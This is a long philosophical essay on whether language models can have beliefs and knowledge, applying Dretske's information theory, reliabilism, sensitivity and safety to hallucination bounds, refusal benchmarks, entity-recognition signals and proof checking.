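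Lotteries cause a different problem. If a few errors in nearby situations are acceptable, a ticket-holder can know before the draw that her ticket will lose. If none are acceptable and every chance event counts as nearby, people know almost nothing about the future. Williamson replies that safety differs from low probability, because many small risks can add up to a large one, whereas someone who is safe from each person who might shoot her is safe from being shot. This explains why he allows no errors, but not why a lottery win counts as nearby and 72 holes-in-one do not.

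Juan Comesaña argues that safety also excludes some knowledge. In his example, Judy is directing guests to a Halloween party, but the host will move the party if Judy sees Michael. One guest decides at the last moment not to come disguised as Michael. Judy gives him the right directions, and he seems to know where the party is. Yet if he had worn the costume, she would have given him the same directions and they would have been wrong.

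Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, replies that a method can include conditions outside the person's head. If the guest's method is to rely on an honest informant, we should ignore situations where Judy would deceive him, and his belief is safe. The greenhouse model's belief is safe too if its method is to rely on a thermometer with a working battery.

This defence needs a limit, since one could make almost any true belief safe by including whatever happened to go right in the description of the method. Grundmann says the choice of what to hold fixed must be well motivated. He considers a clock that works for only one minute a day. Someone who looks at it during that minute does not learn the time, because people who consult a clock intend to rely on one that works all day. A language model may have no such intentions, so we would have to look at what its training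 normally exposes it to. If that is a mixture of true and false pages, its method is not "learning from accurate pages", even when the page it learned from was accurate.

Conditions held fixed as part of a method serve much the same purpose as Dretske's channel conditions, and it is just as hard to say which to include. Williamson accepts that we may have to decide whether a person knows something before we can decide whether an error was close enough to matter. Experiments can show what a model would answer if the question were reworded, the answer resampled or the model retrained, but they cannot show which of those answers bear on whether the model knows.

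## The case that models have no beliefs and so know nothing

Dretske, Goldman and the defenders of sensitivity and safety disagree about what turns a true belief into knowledge, but they all start with a belief. If language models have no beliefs, none of the four answers about the Finnish speaker is knowledge, whatever caused it and however often the model is right. (Radford, who thought that Albert knew when the queen died without believing it, might disagree.)

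### Predicting text without believing it

A person who says that Berlin is the capital of Germany usually does so because they think it is true. A language model outputs "Berlin" because training made that word probable in that context. If the prompt is the opening of a novel in which Bonn is still the capital, the same model may be just as likely to output "Bonn". Pre-training fits the model to its text, whether true or false, and outputting a false word has no consequences for the model. A model can therefore seem to have nothing that amounts to taking an answer to be true.

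Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything", because all it does is predict sequences (quoted in Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, call it a "category mistake" to attribute human-like knowledge to models. They define belief as a mental state in which one takes something to be true, and hold that machines have no mental states. But a definition of belief cannot settle whether a network has such states, which is the point in dispute.

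Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more detailed argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Suppose someone asks Sita, a New Yorker, how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near that station, and she answers from those beliefs. A model, they say, has no memories of either place and only calculates which text is likely to follow the question. If it believes anything, it has only "beliefs about the statistical correlations between tokens", the pieces of text it processes.

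People who argue that models have no beliefs support this with several claims about how models work. One is that a model converts "bat" into the same numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true of the first step, but later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Another is that the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and has no way to identify which it is processing. But the nerves from the eye and the ear also carry similar electrical pulses, and people still have beliefs about what they see and hear.

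The main argument that models have no beliefs is that developers train them only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of training does not determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people keep track of many truths because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Similarly, a network may predict a physics textbook better if it represents some physics.

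Users can learn from models even if the sceptics are right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get knowledge from a model's output, much as drivers get it from a fuel gauge, which has no beliefs.

### Answers that shift with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability in models' behavior is potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. On one theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. If a small change in the prompt makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that explains everything it does.

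They offer two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, whose beliefs last only as long as the conversation. The same model would then want to win in a conversation where it plays chess, but not in one where it writes a poem. Or perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe, as an actor can say on stage that Bonn is Germany's capital while believing that it is Berlin. But the second reply needs evidence of what the model believes apart from what it says, which requires looking inside the network.

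The behaviour of recent systems weakens the sceptic's case. Goldstein and Levinstein describe programming agents that make a plan, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believed the code would work and then found that it did not.

The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. The associations in a model's fixed weights may therefore not count as beliefs, but its activations do respond to evidence in the prompt. On Helton's view, a model that recalls that a composer's mother tongue was Finnish might believe this only while it is answering. A belief that brief is enough for Dretske's purposes, because he never said how long a belief must last.

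### How Dretske explained false belief

Dretske needed a separate theory of belief because beliefs, unlike information, can be false. He used a map to explain how a belief can be false. A patch of blue ink on a map means there is water at that place. If the mapmaker made a mistake and the place is dry, the patch carries no information about water. But it still means there is water there, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information, so the map is wrong.

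Dretske held that structures in the brain acquire their roles through learning, since nobody assigns those roles. An adult teaches a child what a bird is by showing the child birds and other things and correcting mistakes. Eventually something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird.

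Learning of this kind also involves discarding information. Birds differ in colour, size and posture, and the child has learned what a bird is only when all of them set off the same internal structure. A television set transmits much information but does not group it in this way, so it recognises nothing. Dretske also thought that beliefs help to control behaviour, and described them as having "a hand on the steering wheel".

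One difficulty is determining which information a structure developed to carry. All water contains oxygen, so every example that teaches a child about water also carries information about oxygen. Dretske's solution was to test the child on rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child does not call them water, the structure responds to water and not to oxygen.

### Facts about the world or facts about text?

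Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, corrects the network somewhat as the adult corrects the child. But in pre-training it corrects only predictions about text. An accurate account of a composer's life might say that she spoke Finnish. When a network learns to predict the word "Finnish" in that account, does the resulting structure have the role of indicating her language, or only the word?

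The argument that a network represents "only the word" is strongest if the network can never tell the word from the thing it stands for. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. The state evolved because it helped toads catch flies, but Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that it represents small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. A network that receives only text might likewise represent only what is written. Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors can mislead a network may seem to support this.

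Errors after bad training do not show that a network represents only text. If a teacher always called aeroplanes "birds", a child would form a structure that meant something like "bird or aeroplane", but it would still be about flying things and not about the teacher's words.

Text also contains many cases where what someone says or believes is false. Characters in stories have false beliefs, and journalists correct politicians. A network can better predict the correction if it has a structure that responds to the fact and not to the politician's claim. These cases play the same role for a network that rust and air play in Dretske's test. Post-training can add more direct feedback, for example when a developer runs a program that the model wrote and checks whether it works.

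Some networks do develop structures for things that their training text never shows. The Othello model kept an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed this record, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. A sceptic can reply that the board follows from the list of moves, and so is still a fact about the text. This reply works less well for a 2024 experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein also describe, in which Adam Shai and co-workers trained networks on symbols produced by a process whose own states never appeared in the data. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far, so the networks were tracking a cause of their training data.

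So prediction can give a structure a role that concerns more than words, but it need not do so for every subject. Suppose a network has a structure for "this person's mother tongue is Finnish", developed from thousands of accurate texts about many people. A surname sets it off in case B, as the aeroplane set off the child's structure, and a made-up biography sets it off in case C. The model then has a belief in both cases, though on Dretske's theory neither belief is knowledge. If the network instead has only a link from certain surnames to the word "Finnish", the model in case B may have no belief about the person.

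Dretske's theory is hard to apply to models for two reasons. First, he described only learning from perceived examples, but even children do not learn what a mother tongue is just by looking at people. Second, his theory seems to require that the structure carry the information by the end of the learning period, which is difficult because web text contains many errors. However, he allowed that a child's training might produce only "some approximation" to the concept of water, and a model could need the same allowance.

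### Standards for belief in a network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a network's internal state is like a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state should mostly match the truth on questions the model would be expected to get right. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell seemed to have found such states with probes that separated true statements from false ones. But their statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently found something that accompanies truth in simple sentences. This shows a fault in the probes but leaves open whether the network had a more accurate state that they missed.

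Accuracy also cannot show whether a state is about the world or about text. Researchers have to test the state on settled facts, most of which are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A state that tracked what most people believe would score just as well.

*Coherence* means that a model's beliefs should fit together and stay the same when reworded. A model that is 90 per cent confident of a statement should be 10 per cent confident of its negation. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report confidence that obeys such basic rules of probability. Fierro and colleagues found a small inconsistency in Meta's Llama 3, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Many people would say the same, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not require models to be more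 coherent than people.

*Uniformity* means that the network should mark truth in the same way whatever the subject. If a high value meant "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic, the state would fail this condition. Researchers at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. This shows uniformity across languages, but it does not show that the model marks truth in the same way across subjects.

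The fourth standard, *use*, requires the state to guide the model's output. The record of the Othello board meets this standard, since changing it changes the predicted moves. The record is also accurate, but it covers only one game. None of these findings meets all four standards, and Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether models have beliefs remains open.

A state could meet all four conditions without being a belief on Dretske's theory. If somebody set a network's weights at random and they happened to match a trained model's, its states would play the same roles as the trained model's, but they would not have acquired those roles through learning. This difference does not matter for existing models, because they all acquired their weights through training.

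### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues asked specialists whether models know things and received 105 responses, about half from philosophers and just over a third from computer scientists. Participants read a fictional story in which a scientist uses DNA and forensic evidence to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated how much they agreed with five statements about what it takes to know this, each based on a different definition of knowledge.

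The most popular definition in both groups required the belief to come from intellectual virtue, which roughly means that the believer is aiming at the truth. Among the philosophers, 62 per cent accepted it, as did 57 per cent of the computer scientists. Justified true belief did equally well among the computer scientists, but only 47 per cent of the philosophers accepted it. The groups divided over true belief alone, which 52 per cent of the computer scientists accepted and 49 per cent of the philosophers rejected. Most philosophers also rejected a definition based on useful predictions, and majorities of both groups rejected the view that knowledge is too basic to define.

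Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54 per cent of the philosophers in the survey said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory, including 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists. Few participants denied that non-human entities can know things, though some may have been thinking of animals.

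These figures are only a rough guide to expert opinion. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. About 38 were computer scientists, so one person's answer changes that group's percentage by almost three points. The participants were also judging the models of 2024. The survey did not ask whether models have beliefs, so someone who answered "no" may have thought that models lack beliefs or that their beliefs lack justification.

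None of the survey's five definitions is Dretske's, so the results cannot show how many participants would accept that a model knows something if information caused its belief. The survey also lists justified true belief as Nozick's definition, although Nozick is known for requiring sensitivity.

### Tacit knowledge

Some views also grant models a lesser kind of knowledge. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with "a kind of animal knowledge", because they cannot explain why what they know is well founded. Dretske would not have thought this a defect, since he wanted his account of knowledge to cover animals such as his dog.

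Céline Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends the more developed view that models can have tacit knowledge. Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised every sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower and another for those about the Brandenburg Gate. The network has tacit knowledge of where the sights are only in the second case.

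Martin Davies, who developed this account in 1990, set three conditions. The inputs and outputs must be about something, the same mechanism must handle inputs that share a meaning, and those inputs must have a common feature that engages the mechanism. Davies thought neural networks of this type failed the third condition, because their activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns of activity need only be similar enough to engage the same mechanism.

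Her evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model then generated text saying that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Such edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, an edit should have changed only one. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is less clear where the shared mechanism is.

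Tacit knowledge does not require belief, and Budding leaves open whether models have beliefs. People tacitly know the grammar of their language, but they are often unaware of its rules and use them only to speak and understand. A belief, by contrast, can affect all sorts of reasoning and action. The edited fact about the Eiffel Tower is more like a belief in this respect, since it also affected the description of a walk. A mechanism that responds in the same way to many different sentences does what Dretske required of the child's structure for birds, so evidence of tacit knowledge is some evidence of belief in his sense.

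But tacit knowledge does not require truth either. After the edit, the model met Davies's conditions for the Eiffel Tower being in Berlin about as well as it had met them for Paris. It would also meet them equally well in cases A and C, because the conditions concern how a network handles a sentence, not whether the sentence's source knew the composer or made her up.

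## How wide a range of answers must be right before one of them counts as knowledge

Even if language models have beliefs, theories of knowledge disagree about how many of a model's other answers must be right before a given answer counts as knowledge. For example, a model may always give Einstein's birthday correctly but invent a date for someone who hardly appears in its training text. The theories differ on whether the invented date counts against the answer about Einstein.

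### A meter that works below 100

Dretske raised this question with an imaginary meter for some quantity Q. The meter is always accurate below 100 and erratic above it, but its users don't know this. One of them reads 84 and believes that Q is 84. The meter would not have shown 84 unless Q was 84, but she would have believed a reading of 104 just as readily, and that reading could have been wrong. Does she know that Q is 84?

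The employer whose staff write "Herman" to spare Barbara is in a similar position, since an employer who trusts a memo naming Nancy would also have trusted one naming Herman.

Dretske describes three ways of defining the channel, which differ in the signals they count toward its equivocation. A narrow channel includes only signals that would have produced the same belief. Only a memo naming Nancy would make the employer believe that Nancy was chosen, and such a memo is never wrong, so the employer knows this. A wide channel includes every signal that would have produced a belief about who was chosen. The memos naming Herman then add equivocation, so the employer doesn't know who was chosen even when the memo names Nancy. A sceptic would include every signal that could produce any belief. Since people can always misperceive something, no channel would then be free of equivocation and nobody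 would know anything.

Dretske chose the narrow channel in 1981 but later took no side, calling the matter a "choice point". He thought communication theory could be used to express an answer to such a question but not to find one. Externalists can choose either channel. They agree that the user need not know about the meter's faults but disagree about which of its readings matter.

Dretske supports the wide channel with the example of a chronic liar who unintentionally tells the truth. Nobody learns anything by trusting him. But the narrow channel excludes him too, because he might have said the same thing if it had been false. It also excludes Henry among the fake barns, because a fake would have given him the same belief. A reading of 84, however, is never true by accident.

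Most instruments also have a limited range. A fever thermometer would give wrong readings in an oven, but a nurse who would trust it even there can still learn from it that a patient's temperature is 38°C. The user of the Q meter seems worse off because she may well come across values above 100. That makes her careless, but it is a weak reason to deny that she knows the value of Q when the reading is perfectly reliable.

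Dretske's gullible man would have believed in the three elephants if someone had merely told him about them, so a false report could have given him the same belief. If he knows about the elephants because he sees them, the narrow channel must include only what he could have seen, not what he could have heard. Nozick held the believer's method fixed for the same reason.

### Which facts a model makes up

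Just as the meter becomes erratic at some point, a language model becomes unreliable roughly where facts become too rare in its training text. Suppose a model gives the right birthday for 80 people in 100 and picks a random date for the other 20. If all 365 dates are equally likely, each birthday generates log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits. On a wide channel that includes all 100 people, the average equivocation is 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7 bits, so the model doesn't know any of the birthdays. On the narrow channel, it can know Einstein's, because its guesses about obscure people could not give it a false belief about his.

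The generality problem arises again here, because the wide channel is harder to define for a model than for the employer, who had only one question. The model knows when Einstein was born if the channel includes only answers to "When was Einstein born?", which excludes the invented dates, but not if it includes answers to every question about birthdays, or every factual question.

The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived for invented birthdays rests on an idea of Alan Turing's. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So the share of birthday statements in the training text that are the only one about that person indicates how often further statements would be about people whose birthday isn't in the text. After pre-training, a network tends to state birthdays for such people about that often too.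 It can only guess them, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

Their theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern. It holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and N is the number of training statements. With s = 0.2, w = 364 and N = 1 billion, the error rate is at least 0.19 − δ.

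The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If the statements to which the network gives more than a certain probability make up 60 per cent of what it produces but 50 per cent of the training text, δ is 0.1. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a network with a large δ could predict the text better by lowering or raising the probabilities of all those statements together.

The theorem uses the number of facts a model has seen once only to indicate how many others are missing. It doesn't imply that the model gets those facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come very close to the minimum error rate, which it could not do if it usually failed on facts it had seen once. A model can therefore know a composer's mother tongue from a single page.

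Kalai and Santosh Vempala had published an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They pointed out that few titles of academic articles are likely to appear only once in a large body of text, so there is no statistical reason that models must invent them. But the result gives only a minimum for errors, and other faults can add more. In May 2025, three popular chatbots gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation.

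Later work suggests that the formula is only a rough guide to real models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the exact effect of facts seen once varied greatly with the type of model, its size and the data. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier version of the bound no longer sets a meaningful limit once the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements missing from it.

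These results apply to models just after pre-training, and a finished system doesn't have to make anything up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers what it can and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never makes a mistake. It would be a poor model of human text, but a user asking for someone's birthday doesn't need a good one.

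Dretske mentions a similar remedy for the meter. If its users knew about the fault, they could ignore every reading above 100, and the meter would be accurate over the whole range they trusted. He regards this as a change in the channel. A model that declined to answer questions about rare facts might change its channel in the same way.

### How a model recognises a name

Some models have internal signals that could make this possible. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models and one of Meta's Llama models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

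They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that split a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones, whatever type of thing the names referred to. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

To find out whether these signals affected the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed the signals while a model was running. When they strengthened the signal for unknown names in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening this signal also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce this signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the signal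 for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

The signals also affect how the network looks up a fact. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the place where the answer will appear, and they draw less on the name when the signal for unknown names is strong. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in a Gemma model that had only been pre-trained, and the same signals affected whether the finished chat model declined to answer. Post-training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use.

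### Does declining narrow the channel?

A model that declines to answer doesn't form a false belief about the birthday it was asked about. On the wide channel, replacing an invented answer with "I don't know" reduces the equivocation. If the model replaced all its invented answers this way, and the rest of its answers depended on the facts, its answer about Einstein would become knowledge. On the narrow channel, that answer was already knowledge, so declining to answer other questions makes no difference to it.

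The model need not be able to report why it declines. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes", although the signal for unknown names could make it decline questions about that name. An internalist might conclude that the model has no grasp of its own limits. For an externalist, it is enough that the model declines in the right cases. Likewise, a user who ignored the meter's readings above 100 out of superstition would still avoid its errors.

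But the familiarity signal doesn't quite separate the questions a model can answer reliably from those it can't, because it tracks only whether a name is familiar, and reliability also depends on the fact in question. Michael Jordan's name is familiar, so the signal may make the model more likely to answer a question about his first schoolteacher even if it has no information about her. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a second signal that would separate right answers from wrong ones when the model did answer. The best one they found in an earlier, similar Gemma model scored 73 on a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect signal scores 100. Someone who used a rule no more accurate than this to decide which of the meter's readings to ignore would still accept many bad ones.

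Whether a model declines also depends on its instructions. A model might stop inventing birthdays when one developer tells it to answer only if it is confident, and start again when another tells it to make its best guess. On the wide channel, the model knows Einstein's birthday under the first instruction but not under the second, although the same texts led to the same answer by the same steps. This seems to be a reason to prefer the narrow channel. A defender of the wide channel could reply that a careful person and a reckless one can also read the same dial, and that only the careful one should count as knowing what it shows.

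### How often models decline

Until recently, few models declined often enough for this to matter. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. They told each model to answer only if it was confident, because not answering was better than being wrong. They defined the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

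GPT-5 got 39 per cent of the questions right, the joint highest share, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 per cent right, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, and was one of only three models to give more right answers than wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared soon afterwards, had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

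Some newer models decline far more often when they don't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised set of questions from October 2026, gives a hallucination rate of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers on the revised questions, with 68 per cent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. If we leave out the partly right answers, about 76 per cent of Fable 5.1's answers were right, compared with 93 per cent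 of Carbon's.

Fable 5.1 rarely declines to answer, and attempted 93.4 per cent of the earlier set of questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, and therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent.

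Even Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 7 per cent of its full answers wrong. If the wide channel includes every question on the test, none of the model's right answers is knowledge. Defenders of the wide channel would have to divide the questions into smaller groups and find groups on which the model makes no mistakes. With the narrow channel, a model with any of these error rates can know the facts that its training text covers well.

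Developers can influence how often a model declines through the way they score it. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, giving one point for a right answer and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. The net score that Jackson and colleagues use takes off one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. It therefore rewards a model for answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a much lower standard than any theory of knowledge would accept.

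A model can learn when to decline to answer without learning more facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics alone to give confidence estimates that matched its accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of rare facts, the model got very few answers right, but its confidence was about as well calibrated as that of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

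A model's stated confidence may still differ from its actual confidence. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If the model did not believe those answers, they would not count as errors in its own channel, which includes only signals that produce beliefs, but they could still mislead a user.

### Bubba and the cube root of 27

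The argument for the wide channel is stronger in mathematics. Dretske imagines that Bubba, the village idiot, assures someone that 3 is the cube root of 27. This could not have been false, so its probability is 1 before Bubba speaks, and it generates log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Any signal carries at least 0 bits, so Bubba's word carries as much information as the fact generates, and anyone who believes him seems to know it.

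Comparing amounts of information makes mathematical knowledge too easy, whereas Dretske's formal definition of information rules it out. The definition requires the probability of a fact to be below 1 before the signal arrives, but a mathematical truth always has a probability of 1. By this definition, not even a proof can carry the information that 3 is the cube root of 27.

Dretske describes three possible solutions. One is to treat probability as the listener's degree of confidence. The listener may then be unsure about the cube root, and Bubba's word may or may not remove the doubt. But this makes knowledge depend on how much the listener trusts Bubba, so a gullible enough listener could learn mathematics from him.

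Another option is to calculate the equivocation from everything Bubba might say, on any topic. He would get most of it wrong, so by this measure nobody could learn the cube root from him. This channel is even wider than the one that included all the memos, and it seems too wide, because it implies that a mathematician who was always wrong about football could not teach anyone algebra. It would be better to include only what the speaker might say about similar mathematical questions.

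In 1981 Dretske took the remaining option, which is to limit the theory to facts that could have been different. This is consistent, but it leaves mathematical knowledge unexplained.

Someone who prefers the narrow channel for memos still has a reason to use a wider one for Bubba. When a fact could have been different, we can ask whether the signal would have changed with it. The cube root of 27 could not have been different, so we can only ask what else Bubba might have said. Goldman's process reliabilism has no special difficulty with mathematics, since believing Bubba has a low success rate on any topic.

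### Widening safety

Sensitivity and safety have the same problem. *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* (Zhao 2021) discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of Mathema, who works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that gives random answers. It happens to show 156, which is right. Because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema's belief is narrowly safe. It is also sensitive, because there is no world in which it is false and he still believes it. But he doesn't know the answer, because he got it by luck.

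Under broad safety, Mathema doesn't have knowledge, because he could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 157. But broad safety needs a limit on which other beliefs count. Pritchard includes every belief that the person could easily have formed on the same basis, while Williamson includes beliefs in similar propositions on a similar basis.

Sven Bernecker's case, which Zhao retells, shows why the limit matters. Mia asks a customer in a football bar about a match and learns that it was a draw. The customers are reliable about who won, but they often get the score wrong. Mia seems to know that the match was a draw, even though the customer could easily have told her the wrong score. If beliefs about the score also had to be right, she wouldn't know this. A model could be in the customer's position if it reliably gave the year of a battle but often got the day wrong.

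Zhao argues that no limit gives the right result in every case, and compares two stories. In the first, which Zhao takes from José Zalabardo, Roger's friend Novak works for the British intelligence service MI6 and is reliable on every subject except one. He falsely believes that MI6 keeps human brains alive in vats and feeds them illusions, and he wants to hide this from Roger. So he tells Roger that MI6 does no such thing, and Roger's resulting belief is true by luck. But it could not easily have been false, and neither could anything else Novak would tell him about MI6, so it is safe even in the broad sense.

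A safety theorist can argue that Roger's belief is unsafe because he could easily have come to believe, falsely, that Novak meant what he said. But the second story, adapted from Jennifer Lackey, is a problem for this argument. Stella, a teacher, believes in creationism, but she teaches from reliable sources that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Most philosophers think her pupils know that humans evolved. Yet they could easily have come to believe, falsely, that Stella believes it too. If the possibility of such an error prevents Roger from knowing, it also prevents the pupils from knowing.

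Dretske's theory separates these two cases without widening the range of answers that must be right. Stella's words depend on her sources, which depend on evidence about human evolution, and her disbelief doesn't change that. Novak's words don't depend on what MI6 does, since he would have given the same denial if it had kept the brains. Both facts could have been different, so the theory applies to them. For facts like these, asking what caused the belief seems to work better than looking for the right range of possible errors. In mathematics, asking what caused the belief gives no answer, because the cube root of 27 could not have been different.

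### What a proof checker adds

In 2026, AI systems wrote long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step. A theorem proved this way generates 0 bits, just as the cube root of 27 does. But the system could have written something else, such as a proof with a gap. If one in eight of its attempts at problems of a certain difficulty is valid, the fact that a particular attempt is valid generates 3 bits. If the checker accepts all valid proofs and no others, its verdict transmits those 3 bits without equivocation.

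Someone who reads the verdict can therefore know, even by Dretske's strict standard, that the system has written a valid proof, and can infer that the theorem is true. Dretske's doubts about closure don't block this inference, because they concerned possibilities that the evidence could not exclude, such as mules painted to look like zebras.

The checker also makes the belief broadly safe. Without it, a mathematician who trusted the system could easily have accepted a faulty proof of a false statement. The checker would have rejected that proof, whatever the statement. It works like a rule of ignoring readings above 100 and is much more dependable than a signal that a name is familiar.

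It doesn't matter how the system found the proof. If Mathema kept pressing the keys of his broken calculator until it showed a number that he could confirm by multiplying 12 by 13 on paper, he would know that the answer was 156, although the calculator was as random as before. Similarly, a system that got only one proof in eight right might not know a theorem when it finished writing the proof, but could know it once it had the checker's verdict. If Stella's pupils can know about evolution despite being wrong about Stella, a user could also know the theorem despite wrongly thinking that the system understood the proof.

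The checker has channel conditions too. The program must contain no error that would make it accept an invalid proof, and the computer must work. The statement in Lean must also mean what mathematicians take it to mean. If one of the definitions is wrong, the checker may correctly accept a proof of a different theorem. Checking the proof again would not reveal this mistake, so someone has to compare the definitions with the theorem mathematicians wanted to prove.

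## What makes a model give the right answer: evidence from training data and from inside the network

No program can check a statement about a composer's childhood the way Lean checks a proof. When a model answers that her mother tongue was Finnish, it matters under most of the theories whether the model recalled this, inferred it from her surname or guessed. The answer is "Finnish" in all three cases, so to find out what produced it, researchers change the training text, the prompt or the network's activations and see whether the answer changes too.

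### Turning Dretske's condition into a test

Dretske requires the feature that carries the information to cause the belief. For the coded knock, one could test this with an equally loud knock in another pattern. For the composer, the feature is the word "Finnish" in the accounts of her life. An experimenter could replace it with "Swedish" in all of them, leave everything else unchanged, retrain the network from the same starting weights, and ask the same question. If the model then answered "Swedish", its original answer depended on what the accounts stated.

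Other changes would help to expose a shortcut or a guess:

| What the experimenter changes | Recall | Rule about names | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finnish" to "Swedish" in the accounts | Answer becomes "Swedish" | Answer stays "Finnish" | No regular effect |
| Her surname to a Swedish one, in the accounts and the question | Answer stays "Finnish" | Answer becomes "Swedish" | No regular effect |
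| The wording of the question | Answer stays "Finnish" | Answer stays "Finnish" | Answer often changes |

Researchers usually remove texts instead of changing what the texts say, and removal is a weaker test. Suppose the model still answers "Finnish" after an experimenter has removed all the accounts. Her surname may have produced the answer both times, or the model may have recalled the answer the first time and used the surname only when it had nothing to recall. If the answer changes, the model may no longer recognise her name, because it appeared only in those accounts.

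Even the full test covers only the path from the accounts to the answer, so it cannot show whether the people who wrote the accounts knew what language she grew up with.

### Removing facts from the training text

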